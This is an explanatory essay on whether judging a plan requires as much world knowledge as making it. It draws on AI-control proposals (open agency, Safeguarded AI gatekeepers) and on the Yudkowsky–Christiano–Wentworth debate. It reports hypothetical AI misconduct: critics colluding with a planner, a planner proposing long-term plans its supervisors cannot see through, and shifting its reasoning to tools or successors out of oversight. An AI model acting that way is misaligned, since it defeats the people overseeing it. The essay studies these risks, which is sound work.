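# Whether judging a plan requires knowing the world as well as the planner does

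## What it takes to judge a plan

Many decisions are about whether to approve somebody else's plan. For example, a planning authority grants or refuses a building permit, and an ethics committee approves a drug trial or sends it back. In each case, a planner has worked out a course of action, and a reviewer must approve it, reject it or rank it against rivals before anyone carries it out. Either can be a person, an organisation or an AI system.

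The reviewer of a plan often knows less about its subject than the planner, who may have spent years on it. Governments have long dealt with this problem, and it now also affects people who want to use AI systems that understand a subject better than the people who must approve the systems' proposals. One argument holds that a reviewer who knows less than the planner cannot judge a plan at all, because predicting a plan's effects is most of the work of making one. Assessing that argument requires defining some terms and being clear about who does which part of the work.

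### Search, prediction and evaluation

To make a good plan, someone has to search many possible plans for a promising one, predict what each candidate would cause, and judge how good or bad those results would be. The last step is called outcome evaluation. A world model is whatever a planner or reviewer uses to make the predictions, such as a computer simulation, a scientific theory, or an engineer's feel for how wet ground behaves.

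Write x for a plan and y for one of the outcomes that might follow from it. A world model supplies P(y | x), the probability of y if x goes ahead. Outcome evaluation supplies V(y), a number for how good y is. The chain runs

x → P(y | x) → V(y)

and the expected value of the plan is the average of the values, each weighted by its probability:

EV(x) = Σ P(y | x) · V(y), summed over all the outcomes y.

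Search is then the hunt for the x with the highest EV.

An outcome in this sense can be a whole history, not just an end state. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of the field, writes the central query to a world model as a probability distribution over trajectories, given a starting state, a sequence of actions and the laws the trajectory must obey. It sets three conditions for a model that can support decisions: its predictions must stay usable over many steps, change in the right direction when the actions change, and respect the laws of the domain. A model can meet one condition and fail another. For example, a forecast that stays the same whatever the planner does may look realistic at every step, but it is useless for choosing between plans.

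Chu and colleagues also insist on separating the world model, which is descriptive, from the planner, which is normative. People who conflate the two lose track of where a failure came from. This matters to a reviewer because two companies could submit identical applications proposing the same harmful project for different reasons. One may correctly forecast the damage to a river but care little about the river, while the other may have good motives but a bad forecast.

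*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) shows how the three tasks fit together inside a machine. The agent's objective is expected reward, summed over time. To plan, it runs its world model forward for each candidate sequence of actions, scores the predicted result, and chooses a sequence after comparing the scores. A reviewer who receives one finished plan doesn't have to search, but still needs an estimate of EV(x), if only to compare the plan with doing nothing.

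The planner and the reviewer may work from different world models, so each has their own P(y | x). The model gap is the difference between what the two can predict. It is separate from any difference in values, so two people who want exactly the same things can still disagree about a plan.

### A mine beside a river

In an imaginary case, a company proposes an open-pit mine beside a river. The rock contains sulfide minerals. Once digging exposes them, they react with air and water, and the water draining from the rock carries dissolved sulfate. To keep the pit dry, the company will have to pump out water, which it plans to release into the river. The law allows no more than 250 milligrams of sulfate per litre of river water. A reviewer at the environmental agency must decide whether the river will stay under the limit.

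If the two streams mix fully and no sulfate drops out on the way, the concentration downstream is

C = (river flow × river sulfate + mine flow × mine sulfate) ÷ (river flow + mine flow).

Suppose the river carries 900 litres a second in an ordinary summer, with 40 mg of sulfate per litre from natural sources. The mine will add 100 litres a second at 1,500 mg per litre. The combined flow will contain (900 × 40 + 100 × 1,500) ÷ 1,000 = 186 mg per litre, so the mine passes.

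Outcome evaluation is almost trivial here, because the law already sets the limit for sulfate and the reviewer only has to compare a number with 250. The company did the search when it chose the depth of the pit, the place for the waste rock and the size of any treatment plant. The reviewer still has to do the prediction, and the arithmetic above is only as accurate as the four numbers that go into it.

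Nobody knows those numbers for certain, so the forecast should be a probability. Suppose the mine is worth +100 if the river stays under the limit and −400 if it does not, and refusing the permit is worth 0. If the chance of a breach is 10%, the expected value is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 400, or +50, and the reviewer should approve. At 25% it is 0.75 × 100 − 0.25 × 400, or −25, and the reviewer should refuse. The break-even point is 20%. A company that believes 10% and a reviewer who believes 25% will therefore disagree about the permit purely because of a model gap, even if they value a clean river identically.

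### Four ways to know less

"The reviewer knows less" can mean several things, and they call for different remedies.

The reviewer may lack facts that the company has. The company has drilled two hundred boreholes and knows that the east wall of the pit will cut through a band of rock rich in sulfide. The reviewer has a summary that omits the band. Her chemistry is correct, but she uses 1,500 mg per litre in the formula instead of 2,500. She therefore calculates 186 mg per litre for the river, when the correct answer is 286.

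Or she may have every borehole log but understand cause and effect less well than the planner does. The logs show plenty of limestone next to the sulfide. She knows that limestone neutralises acid, so she concludes that the drainage will do no harm. Drilling another hundred boreholes would not correct her mistake. The limestone does neutralise the acid, but much of the sulfate stays dissolved in the water and flows into the river.

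Engineers treat not knowing the state of the world and not knowing its rules as separate problems. Zhu sorts the classical methods by whether the agent can observe the state directly and whether it knows the dynamics, the rules by which one state leads to the next. When the agent knows the rules but can't observe the state directly, the task is filtering. The agent assigns a probability to each possible state, uses the rules to carry those probabilities forward, and corrects them by Bayes' rule whenever an observation arrives. When the agent doesn't know the rules, it has to learn them from records of what followed what, which engineers call system identification. In practice a reviewer is often unsure of both, and an agency that demands more drilling because it doesn't understand the chemistry is asking for observations of the state when it needs to learn the rules.

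A third reviewer has the company's data and understanding but lacks the time to do all the calculations. The company ran its water model through a thousand simulated sequences of wet and dry years. The agency has sixty days and one modeller, who runs only the average year. In a drought that cuts the river to 400 litres a second, the same discharge at the same 1,500 mg per litre raises the river's concentration to 332 mg per litre. The modeller could have calculated this but never got to it. He has all the premises and hasn't drawn the conclusion, so it would be misleading to call him ignorant of the world in the way the other two reviewers are.

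Coarser concepts are the weakness a reviewer is least able to notice in herself. Suppose the agency's forms divide rock into ore and waste. The company divides the waste further by sulfide content, and it is weighing two plans that differ only in whether the sulfide-rich waste goes under a clay cover on high ground or in an open heap by the bank. The two plans have the same description on the agency's form. A reviewer who thinks in the form's categories must give them the same probabilities and expected value, however long she studies them.

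Her forecasts may even be correct. She can predict the total tonnage of waste to within a percent and still learn nothing about the river. Zhu describes an extreme version of this in learned world models. A system that compresses every situation into the same constant can predict its own next state perfectly, because that state never changes, but the prediction is useless for making decisions. Less extreme systems may keep the features that are easy to predict and drop the ones that matter for control. Every model leaves things out, and Zhu points out that a model has to capture only the properties relevant to its purpose. The agency's form fails because it omits sulfide content, which is one of those properties.

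### Designs that split planning from approval

For AI, the question comes up most directly in proposals where one system makes plans and others choose among them. Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford, calls his version the open agency model. He contrasts it with the older picture of a unitary agent, a single powerful AI that forms its plans internally and then acts on them. In an open agency, people give goals as prompts to generative models, which produce many different plans, most of which are discarded. Separate AI critics compare and evaluate the rest. Other systems carry out the chosen plan in bounded steps, with budgets and schedules, while independent monitors report on progress so that people can revise the plan. Drexler has in mind projects on the scale of building a factory or developing a drug.

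A human reviewer in this design does little forecasting of her own. In Drexler's later restatement, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), people choose among plans on the advice of AI systems that compete to find problems and discuss the options. Drexler stresses that very capable models could fill any of these roles, so the critics need not be weaker than the planner. That could shrink the gap in knowledge of the world between planner and critics, but a gap remains between the critics and the person who has to decide which of them is right. She can at least insist on clear explanations, since in Drexler's words "poorly explained plans are good candidates for rejection". She also depends on the critics not colluding with the planner. Drexler argues that collusion becomes fragile when the systems are numerous and diverse and have few channels between them.

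David Dalrymple (davidad) divides the work differently. *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* separates three tasks: learning a world model from scientific data while eliciting what the people affected want, planning based on both, and acting in real time. The world model and the people's wishes are therefore explicit before planning starts. Where the evidence does not support a single probability, the model includes a range, and a plan has to work across that range.

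Dalrymple expects more of his reviewers, and expects it earlier. A group of people must fully understand the world model, the way people understand existing science. He offers this as a hypothesis and admits that it is speculative, since the model in MuZero, the game-playing system he cites as a successful case of planning against a separate model, was never trained to be readable. With a model they understood, reviewers could rely on reports about the proposed policy and about where the world is heading without it, instead of tracing each plan through the model by hand. They would then decide together, perhaps by weighted vote, whether to deploy the policy.

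Dalrymple has since marked that draft as largely outdated. He replaced it with a research programme at ARIA, a British government funding agency. The programme's founding document, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), describes a "gatekeeper", an AI whose job is to understand the real-world consequences of another AI's actions and keep that AI within agreed limits. Teams of people audit the mathematical models. A powerful and untrusted AI searches for a proof that the system meets its safety specification. A checker then confirms the proof, and the checker is simple enough for people to verify by hand. The people affected deliberate over how much risk is acceptable and whether to go ahead.

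For the mine, hydrologists and chemists would first agree on a set of models of the river. The AI would then look for a mine design and a proof that the chance of exceeding 250 mg per litre stays below, say, 5% under every model in the set. Officials would decide whether 5% was good enough. An agency with one modeller and sixty days could manage this, because checking a proof takes far less work than finding one. But it wouldn't help an agency that misunderstood limestone, because the proof holds only relative to the models. If the models contained the same mistake and the people who audited them shared it, the checker would still accept the proof.

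The programme has since changed course, which ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) attributes to the speed of progress in frontier AI. By May 2026 the programme had a new director, Nora Ammann, whose second version of *Safeguarded AI* judged timely international agreement on a gatekeeper less likely than before. The programme moved £18 million from fine-tuning AI models into tools for formal modelling and proof. The change did not remove the demand on the human reviewer. Ammann writes that as machines do more of the proving, trust concentrates in the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people have to understand and audit with care.

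## The argument that a reviewer must know as much as the planner

Ammann wants people to understand and audit the assumptions behind a machine's work. They can do that only if auditing takes less knowledge than the planner has. The argument that it takes just as much has five premises:

1. A plan is worth what its consequences are worth.
2. To judge a plan before anyone carries it out, a reviewer must predict those consequences.
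3. Predicting consequences is most of the work of planning.
4. A prediction less accurate than the planner's does not separate good plans from bad ones.
5. The planner predicts better than the reviewer does.

If all five premises are true, the reviewer cannot judge the plan. In the mine example, the company can predict the river better than the agency can, so the premises imply that the agency's verdict on the mine is no more reliable than a coin toss.

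The conclusion follows from premises 1, 2, 4 and 5 alone. Premise 3 answers the obvious objection that the reviewer has a much easier job than the company because she doesn't have to search for a plan. If search is only a small part of planning, skipping it doesn't help her much.

The argument depends mostly on premise 4. Suppose the true chance of a breach is 10%, the company forecasts 10% and the reviewer forecasts 18%. Her forecast is clearly worse, but it is still below the break-even point of 20%, so she approves the mine, which is also the right decision on the company's forecast. Anyone defending premise 4 therefore has to say how inaccurate a prediction must be to stop being useful, and for which plans.

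### Three versions of the conclusion

People who use the argument mean different things by its conclusion. In the global version, a reviewer must predict as well as the planner on every subject. Hardly anyone would defend this once it is stated explicitly, since an official can assess sulfate in a river without knowing how to smelt copper.

The plan-specific version requires the reviewer to know as much as the planner about whatever the plan involves. The 18% forecast shows that even this is too strict as a general rule. It is much more plausible when the plan depends on a fact the reviewer lacks. For instance, the official who didn't know about the sulfide-rich band of rock would have approved a mine that breaks the legal limit.

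A weaker version of the argument is that a reviewer makes more mistakes as the gap between her knowledge of the world and the planner's grows. This is almost certainly true, but it doesn't show that she cannot judge. An agency that gets one permit in ten wrong may still be far better than no agency. How much the mistakes matter depends on how much harm each one does and whether anyone can undo it.

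### Gao, Yudkowsky and Wentworth

Leo Gao, an AI researcher, set out the core of the argument in a short online comment. He wrote that judging whether an outcome is good is much easier than finding a plan that leads to a good outcome. Judging a plan is harder than judging an outcome, because it also requires a world model to predict what the plan will lead to. He suspected that the world model was the hardest part, because it is so difficult to know what one's actions will cause. He also expected the difficulty to grow with the time horizon, as errors accumulate with each step the model predicts. By that reasoning, a plan for a mine that will drain for fifty years is harder to assess than a plan for a trench that will be open for one summer.

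Gao thought that judging a plan still seemed easier than coming up with a good one, even for very difficult tasks. His comment supports premises 2 and 3 but leaves open how a reviewer compares with a better-informed planner, so he needs only the graded version of the argument.

Eliezer Yudkowsky goes much further in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a numbered list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone, available on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In points 28 to 30, he argues that a powerful AI searches options that people don't consider, so they can't check all the possibilities it examined. Its outputs then pass through the real world, a huge domain that people only partly understand, before they have their effects. He concludes that people cannot inspect an output and determine whether its consequences will be good.

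Yudkowsky's point 30 is about what he calls a pivotal act, something large enough to stop anyone else from building an unaligned AI. If people can't already perform such an act, an AI that can must have worked out something about the world that they don't know, at least that a certain sequence of actions leads to the result they want. Yudkowsky infers that people can't work out all the results of that sequence themselves. He argues that if they could foresee every effect of an AI's actions, it would have to be much weaker than they are in that domain. He adds that people couldn't guarantee they had foreseen every effect even if the actions came from a human of equal intelligence who was trying to fool them, so deception is a separate problem from the gap in knowledge.

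He also rules out waiting for results. People normally solve hard problems by trying, failing and trying again, but he thinks the first serious failure with a sufficiently powerful AI would kill everyone. That leaves only foresight feedback, which means judging a plan before its results are known.

Yudkowsky's talk of "all the results" suggests the global version, or something close to it, but he needs only the plan-specific one. He says he would accept a powerful AI that performed a pivotal task with less than a fifty percent chance of killing more than a billion people. A reviewer applying that standard needs to know whether the plan is likely to kill that many people, not everything else it would do. So the facts she lacks must bear on whether people survive, and a plan can use new knowledge without that being true. An AI could use unfamiliar chemistry to make a better battery, and a reviewer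 might still be able to put a limit on the harm. Yudkowsky's answer is that nothing powerful enough to count as pivotal is safe merely because it is weak. That answer applies only to a small class of extreme plans and gives no reason to doubt reviewers of ordinary ones.

Yudkowsky's best-known illustration comes in point 36, where he argues that people can't safely confine a powerful AI while continuing to talk to it. Someone in the thirteenth century who saw a correct design for an air conditioner wouldn't understand why the air comes out cold, because the machine depends on physical laws that nobody then knew. Like the official who misunderstood limestone, this reviewer would gain nothing from more detail. Yudkowsky thinks human minds are also a domain that people understand poorly. He contrasts them with tic-tac-toe, where even a superintelligence might not be able to win.

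John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, thinks the reviewer's trouble starts earlier, because she doesn't know what to ask. *When Money Is Abundant, Knowledge Is The Real Wealth* (2020) gives the example of Louis XV of France, who died of smallpox in 1774, the same year a dairy farmer protected his wife and children with cowpox. The king could have paid for any remedy in the country, but thousands of healers claimed to have one, and he couldn't tell which was right. Wentworth concludes that money can't buy expertise for people who can't distinguish it from noise.

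In a 2022 exchange with Christiano and others, Wentworth argued that most of the difficulty in most fields lies in working out which questions to ask and what to pay attention to, which already takes expertise. Somebody objected that a person who couldn't pick out a good hacker could still check whether a particular hack worked. Wentworth replied that whether it works is only one of the relevant questions. A good programmer also cares whether other people can understand the code and change it later, and a novice wouldn't think to check that.

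He applied the same idea to shopping in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024). He wrote that if he thoroughly researched a random object in his house, he would usually find that it made his life worse in ways he hadn't noticed and would have paid to avoid. Buyers don't notice these defects, so manufacturers have little reason to fix them. He later gave the example of a desk, chair and screen that hold the neck at an awkward angle. The user adjusts without thinking, feels sore hours later and has to investigate to find out why.

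Wentworth's other cases involve several kinds of failure. A customer who receives a large chunk of code from a contractor can't easily confirm that it has no security holes, which is a failure to predict what the program will do. Wentworth also says he couldn't verify a proof that a certain fridge was the best one for him, because he doesn't understand his own long-term values well enough. That is a problem with outcome evaluation. It would remain even if he knew exactly how the fridge would perform, so it doesn't support premise 3 or premise 4.

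One critic accused Wentworth of showing that some properties are hard to verify and then writing as if most important ones were. In his reply under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth denied needing the larger claim. He said that one hard-to-verify property that people's survival depends on is enough to stop them from handing over the work of making AI safe. He therefore needs the plan-specific version only for that property. This is a good argument against trusting a reviewer with everyone's survival, but a much weaker one against a planning authority, which can miss one defect in a building and still prevent many others.

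### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and invented the standard method of training AI models on human ratings, answered Yudkowsky in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He called the claim that people couldn't verify an AI's proposals "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". He wrote that it doesn't fit experience in research and development, where checking work is much easier than producing it in almost every field.

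When a reader asked for examples, he began with his own subject, theoretical computer science, where a mediocre researcher can recognise an important new idea without being able to come up with one. In machine learning, a paper often doesn't contain enough data to settle whether it is good, but independent replication or access to the code can supply the rest. Checking software is easier than writing it if the reviewer can use the program, the programmer explains clearly what they did and why, and there are good tests. It is far easier for physicists to confirm that general relativity explains known phenomena than it would have been for them to invent the theory. They can also check how results from the Large Hadron Collider support a claim without being able to build the collider.

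Christiano argued that someone who can run experiments on a graphics processor or a quantum computer can tell whether it is any good much more easily than they could build one. He thought the same was almost certainly true of a design and manufacturing process, though he had less first-hand experience of that. He extended the claim to philosophy, forecasting and ideas for making AI safe. He admitted that the evidence in these areas is less objective, and it helps there to require a convincing justification.

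So the claim assumes that the reviewer has more than the plan to go on. Christiano's reviewer can test the work or question whoever did it, and can often do both. That reasonably describes most engineering, but it is very different from Yudkowsky's case, in which the test itself might kill everyone.

Christiano also doubts that the case is realistic. He agrees that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but thinks they can learn a lot from experiments and failures before then. He expects early powerful systems to carry out large projects by combining smaller tasks that they learned with quick feedback. He sees no need for a single pivotal act, since AI systems could reduce the danger gradually, for instance by advancing safety research. He also questions premise 5, suggesting that AI systems might understand roughly the same things as people, only slightly better, or might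 understand less and make up for it with speed.

In another exchange, Wentworth argued that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every problem. He said almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing an error carried the death penalty. Christiano replied that nobody would be competent to write papers under that rule either. He said a meaningful chance of catching a bad piece of work is enough for delegating work to AI. He can therefore accept the graded version of the argument and still think review is worthwhile.

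Christiano also distinguished finding a flaw from confirming one. A reviewer may be unlikely to find a security hole in a long program by herself, but she can usually confirm one that somebody points out, and he expects AI assistants to point them out. One objection is that fixing each reported flaw never establishes that none remain. A reviewer could follow the procedure faithfully and still approve a program with a hole that no assistant had mentioned, which matters far more when a single hole is fatal.

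### Finished objects and untried plans

Much of the dispute comes from the choice of examples. Some involve things a reviewer can try out, while others involve plans nobody has carried out. The two sides often answer an example of one kind with an example of the other.

| Example | Who uses it | What the reviewer has to go on |
|---|---|---|
| An AI's pivotal act | Yudkowsky | An untried plan, with no second attempt |
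| Air conditioner in the thirteenth century | Yudkowsky | A design for a machine that nobody has switched on |
| Smallpox remedies | Wentworth | Treatments that people could test, given time and patients |
| Household goods | Wentworth | Finished objects in daily use |
| A contractor's code | Wentworth | A finished program that the customer can run |
| Theories in physics | Christiano | A finished theory and existing observations |
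| Software and research papers | Christiano | Finished work, with tests, code or replications |
| Processors and quantum computers | Christiano | Mostly a working machine, sometimes only a design |
| Ideas for making AI safe | Christiano | Mostly untried proposals, with a justification |

Christiano's most convincing examples are nearly all finished things. Premise 2 doesn't fully apply to these, because the reviewer can observe at least some of the consequences instead of predicting them. A person who runs a new processor for a day can see that it is fast without knowing any semiconductor theory. His examples of untried work are the processor design, where he says he has less experience, and the fields where he says the evidence is less objective. He may well be right about these examples, but they are much weaker evidence against the claim that people can't foresee what a plan will do.

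A trial can reduce how much a reviewer needs to know. Somebody who switched on the thirteenth-century air conditioner would feel the cold air within minutes, without learning any physics. But they would not find out that some refrigerants damage the ozone layer, which scientists worked out only in the 1970s, because a trial reveals only the effects that occur during it and that somebody thinks to look for.

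Wentworth's household goods are also finished objects, and he finds them badly made. If buyers misjudge a chair they sit in every day, they are unlikely to judge a plan on paper any better. Still, the chair does hold them up, and another reply under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* noted that it is far easier to check that a chair is comfortable to sit in than to make one. A different critic complained that Wentworth was attacking the claim that checking is easy, when Christiano claimed only that it is easier than doing the work. Checking can be hard and still be easier than making, as when a buyer can't spot that a chair holds her neck at a bad angle but would have made a worse one herself.

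The mine is one of the untried plans. The agency can't let the company dig for ten years before deciding whether to grant the permit. It can ask for a test pit or for records from similar mines, but it still has to predict how well those results will apply to this river.

### The exchange with Conjecture

Christiano's most direct challenge to premise 5 came in December 2022, in an online discussion with Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, an AI safety company. Christiano proposed that people should judge an AI's plans with the help of other AI systems. Alfour asked how those helpers could judge plans unlike any that people had tried before. He described a case in which people and a supervising AI can reliably evaluate plans that reach one day ahead, and a planning AI learns not to propose bad ones. The planning AI then gains the ability to plan years ahead and proposes a bad long-term plan, which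 the supervisors approve because they can't see that far.

Christiano asked how the planning AI had learned to plan years ahead without years of practice. Whatever the answer was, he would try to show that the supervising AI could learn the same way. For example, if the planner had improved by reasoning more deeply, the supervisor could too.

Alfour answered that the planner would learn from practice on more and more complicated tasks in the real world. It might search the internet for teaching methods, try ten of them and find that only the last one worked. Eventually it would learn enough general techniques to invent new ones quickly, and its behaviour would become unpredictable. He didn't see how a supervisor that never acted in the world could keep up.

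In Christiano's design, however, the supervisor has all the information that the planner has. The two are parts of one model and learn from the same experiments. If the planner tries ten teaching methods and nine fail, the supervisor learns that too. Training rewards the planner for plans that people, with the supervisor's help, judge to be good. It rewards the supervisor for answering questions about effects, such as how turning on a machine will change the temperature of a room.

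Alfour did not name anything that would help the planner but not the supervisor. He raised a different worry, that the planner would come to rely on outside tools or build a successor, so that much of the thinking would happen where the supervisor couldn't see it. Christiano called this passing the buck. If the successor is hard to align, somebody still has to explain why, and they can't simply say that the successor will build another successor.

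Christiano had the stronger argument, at least on whether a supervising AI must fall behind. But his proposal doesn't show that a weak reviewer can judge a strong planner. He wanted the supervisor's answers to be at least as correct as the planner's own implicit beliefs, which is close to what the plan-specific version requires, and he was trying to achieve this by closing the model gap. A person still has to decide whether the supervisor's answers are good, and she may know much less than either part of the model. Christiano said his own work focused on the further danger that the planner may understand something about a plan's consequences that the supervisor doesn't use in its answers, even though the two share the same internals.

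By 2026, neither side had persuaded the other. *Transcript*, by the LessWrong user gustaf (2026), records a debate that August in which Yudkowsky said that current human institutions could not align superintelligence. His opponent, Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of a new organisation called Resolution, signalled strong disagreement. Christiano's own optimism has limits. In *Paul Christiano*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) reports that Christiano expects better graders, the systems that score a model's work in training, to help for the next few generations of models. Beyond that, he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence.

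## Whether predicting consequences or searching for plans is harder

Gao suspected that prediction is the hardest part of planning, and premise 3 of the argument is much the same claim. Christiano's examples suggest instead that the hard part is coming up with the idea. If most of the effort goes into search, a reviewer with the same world model as the planner can check a finished plan with a tiny fraction of the effort it took to find, but if most of it goes into prediction, she has to repeat nearly everything the planner did.

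"Harder" can also mean needing more computing time or needing more knowledge. Search mostly needs computing time, while prediction needs both. A faster computer can search more mine designs, but it can't determine how much sulfide is in the east wall. Skipping the search therefore helps an agency that has the company's data and understanding but only sixty days, but it doesn't help an official who misunderstands limestone.

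### Counting the work

If a plan has 8 steps and the planner can choose among 10 options at each step, there are 10⁸, or 100 million, possible plans. A reviewer with one finished plan has to make only 8 predictions, one for each step. Real planners skip most of the possible plans, but even a planner that examined one in ten thousand would consider 10,000.

How much work the reviewer saves depends on what the reviewer has to establish. Eight predictions are enough to check that the plan reaches its goal, but showing that no better plan exists could take the whole search. Permit decisions mostly involve the easier check, since the environmental agency asks whether the river will stay under 250 mg per litre, not whether the company's plan for the mine is the best possible.

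Prediction errors, by contrast, accumulate with each step. If each predicted step has a 2% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, an 8-step forecast is free of error 85% of the time, but a 50-step forecast only 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36). Raising that to 90% would require cutting the error per step to about 0.2%. If a reviewer uses the planner's model, her forecast has the same errors, even though she skips the search. If she instead uses her own model, and it is wrong 4% of the time at each step, her 50-step forecast is free of error only 13% of the time.

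This calculation is crude, because many errors make no difference to the decision and errors are rarely independent. One mistake about the chemistry of a river, for example, can spoil every later step. But in practice, predictions do get less accurate the further ahead they go. In *Imagine-then-Plan*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to predict what would happen next in a text-based simulation of household tasks. When they compared the facts in its predictions with those in the simulation, accuracy fell with each further step. An agent that used the predictions succeeded most often when it looked three steps ahead, and did worse when it looked further.

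### Problems with known rules

In chess or Go, a program that has the rules can predict exactly what position any sequence of moves will lead to. It doesn't know what the opponent will do, but it can work through the possible replies, and almost all the effort goes into this search.

Chance makes checking harder even when the rules are known. In *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*, Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk studied how the work of checking and finding plans grows with the size of a problem. When every action has a predictable effect, checking a plan of moderate length is quick, because the reviewer can follow the steps to see where they lead. Finding such a plan is NP-complete, which means no known method is fast in every case. When actions have uncertain effects, checking even a single plan can be very hard. It is PP-complete, roughly as hard as deciding whether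 more than half of an enormous number of equally likely cases turn out well. Finding a plan also requires searching among the possible plans.

One example is building a sand castle. Digging a moat works half the time. Building the castle works half the time if there is a moat and a quarter of the time if there isn't. The plan "dig once, then build once" therefore succeeds with probability ½ × ½ + ½ × ¼, or 37.5%. The reviewer has to consider only two cases here, moat or no moat, but each additional uncertain fact can double the number of cases, so thirty such facts can produce more than a billion.

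A reviewer can often avoid this by sampling. If she simulates the plan 1,000 times and counts the successes, her estimate will usually be within about three percentage points of the true probability. That is good enough unless the plan is borderline or she is worried about a rare outcome. About 90% of such batches would miss a disaster with a 1 in 10,000 chance. Littman and colleagues also take the model as given, so their results apply to reviewers who lack time rather than knowledge.

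Even when checking is easy in principle, a particular reviewer may be bad at it. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning*, tested GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, on puzzles with exact rules. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers to make 24. In graph colouring, no two connected points may share a colour. In Blocksworld, the player finds a series of moves to restack some blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same problem in disguised wording. GPT-4 proposed every answer, and either GPT-4 itself or a simple program that was always right checked it. If the checker rejected an answer, GPT-4 tried again, up to 15 times.

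| Puzzle | Solved at first attempt | Solved with GPT-4 checking | Solved with the program checking | Correct answers that GPT-4 rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 21% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 96% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 15% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 97% |

A mediocre planner can do well by guessing repeatedly if its reviewer is reliable. In the results with a program as the reviewer, GPT-4 learned only whether each answer was right or wrong. When the program also identified the first faulty move, success in Blocksworld rose to 87%, but detailed criticism added little elsewhere. Most of the gain from the program's review remained when GPT-4 received no criticism and answered the same question up to 15 times, until the program accepted an answer.

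GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings, although checking one only requires looking at each connection in turn. So a reviewer may be unable to check a solution even when checking is easier than solving. Newer models have improved. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025), a model's criticism of its own plans raised accuracy from 20.3% to 29.7% on one set of problems written in ordinary language. The model rejected few good plans (high recall) but approved some bad ones (lower precision). *Governance Records as Supervision* (2026) still reports results consistent with limits on self-correction when models lack a reliable outside signal.

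### Systems that learn how the world behaves

DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi by searching with rules that its programmers supplied. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero, a program that was not given the rules and had to learn from experience what its moves would lead to.

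MuZero has three parts. The first turns the current board or screen into a set of numbers called the internal state. The second takes an internal state and a possible action, and predicts the next internal state and any immediate reward. The third estimates how good a state is and which actions look promising. MuZero can search through predicted futures by applying the second part repeatedly. The internal state doesn't have to contain enough information to reconstruct the board, because MuZero is trained only to predict rewards, values and choices of action accurately.

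Schrittwieser and colleagues then kept the trained program fixed and varied how much it searched. In Go, MuZero played about as well as a version of AlphaZero that had a perfect model, even when both searched for 10 seconds per move instead of the tenth of a second used in training. In Atari video games, extra search helped much less, and the benefit levelled off at around 100 simulations. The researchers suggested that the model might be less accurate in Atari. But MuZero also played well with a single simulation, so during training it may already have learned most of what search could add. A model that works for the way MuZero plays may still be wrong about strategies it would never use.

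A later experiment separates the possible causes better. In *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, Zhang and Li (2026) used two existing world models that compress camera images into numbers and predict how those numbers will change. A planner scores each sequence of actions by how close its predicted result is to an image of the goal. Zhang and Li kept the models and the scoring fixed and varied how widely the planner searched and how often it replanned. Because the tasks were simulated, the researchers could also run every candidate sequence from the same starting point and see which ones worked.

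In a maze task, a narrow search usually found a successful plan, but the system often chose one that failed. The final candidates included a successful one in 90.3% of episodes, while the top-scored candidate succeeded in only 56.2% and a random candidate in 34.0%. In a task of pushing a T-shaped block into place, the main problem was search, since the narrow search found a successful candidate in only 26.4% of episodes. Scoring 9,000 sequences instead of 320 raised the success rate of a single plan from 12.5% to 67.4%.

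Bad choices can come from bad predictions or from a bad measure of success. To tell these apart, Zhang and Li replaced each predicted result with the actual one and scored it the same way. They measured error on a scale where 0 means always choosing the best candidate and 1 means choosing at random. In the maze, the error fell from 0.61 to 0.06 for one of the models, so nearly all of it came from prediction. In the block task, it fell only from 0.58 to 0.53, because the distance between two compressed images was a poor guide to whether the block was in the right place. The main problem there was evaluating outcomes, which the argument for premise 3 treats as the easy part.

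Replanning hid many of these mistakes. After the wide search, the maze system's top-scored candidate did no better than a random finalist. Yet the system succeeded 91.0% of the time when it stopped after each stage to look at the result and plan again, compared with 77.1% when it made one plan and followed it to the end. A reviewer who has to approve an entire plan in advance can't rely on such corrections. An AI system's good record on tasks where it can adjust as it goes is therefore weak evidence that it can judge a plan that can't be revised along the way.

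How much search a system needs varies widely, even within one task. In *How Much Planning Is Enough?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) kept the world models fixed and reduced the number of sequences the planners scored, aiming to stay within two percentage points of the original success rate. Across 16 combinations of model and task, 30% of the original search was enough on average. In 14 of the 16, success on fresh test episodes was no more than two points below the original. In a task of moving a robotic arm to a target, two of the models needed 80% of the original search, while a third, INTACT, needed 3.3%. INTACT's training helps it propose good actions from the start, so it had in effect done much of its search in advance. A planner with enough experience may find search easy on a problem where a novice would have to try thousands of options.

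### How accurate a judge of plans has to be

A planner that searches needs something to judge the candidates. In *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, Chen, White and colleagues (2024) tested how good that judge needs to be. They used the same language model to write all the candidate answers, which were database queries and short programs for school mathematics. They simulated judges of different quality by giving each one access to the right answer and reversing its scores at random. In the simplest method, the judge picked the best of several finished answers. In tree search, the judge decided at every step which unfinished answer to extend.

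Tree search consistently did worse than the simpler methods when the judge was at most 80% accurate. It did better only at about 90%, because one wrong judgment early on could commit it to the wrong branch. The language models that Chen and colleagues tested as judges were mostly less accurate than that. GPT-4 Turbo, the best of them, preferred the correct database query about 76% of the time, though it reached 94% on the mathematics.

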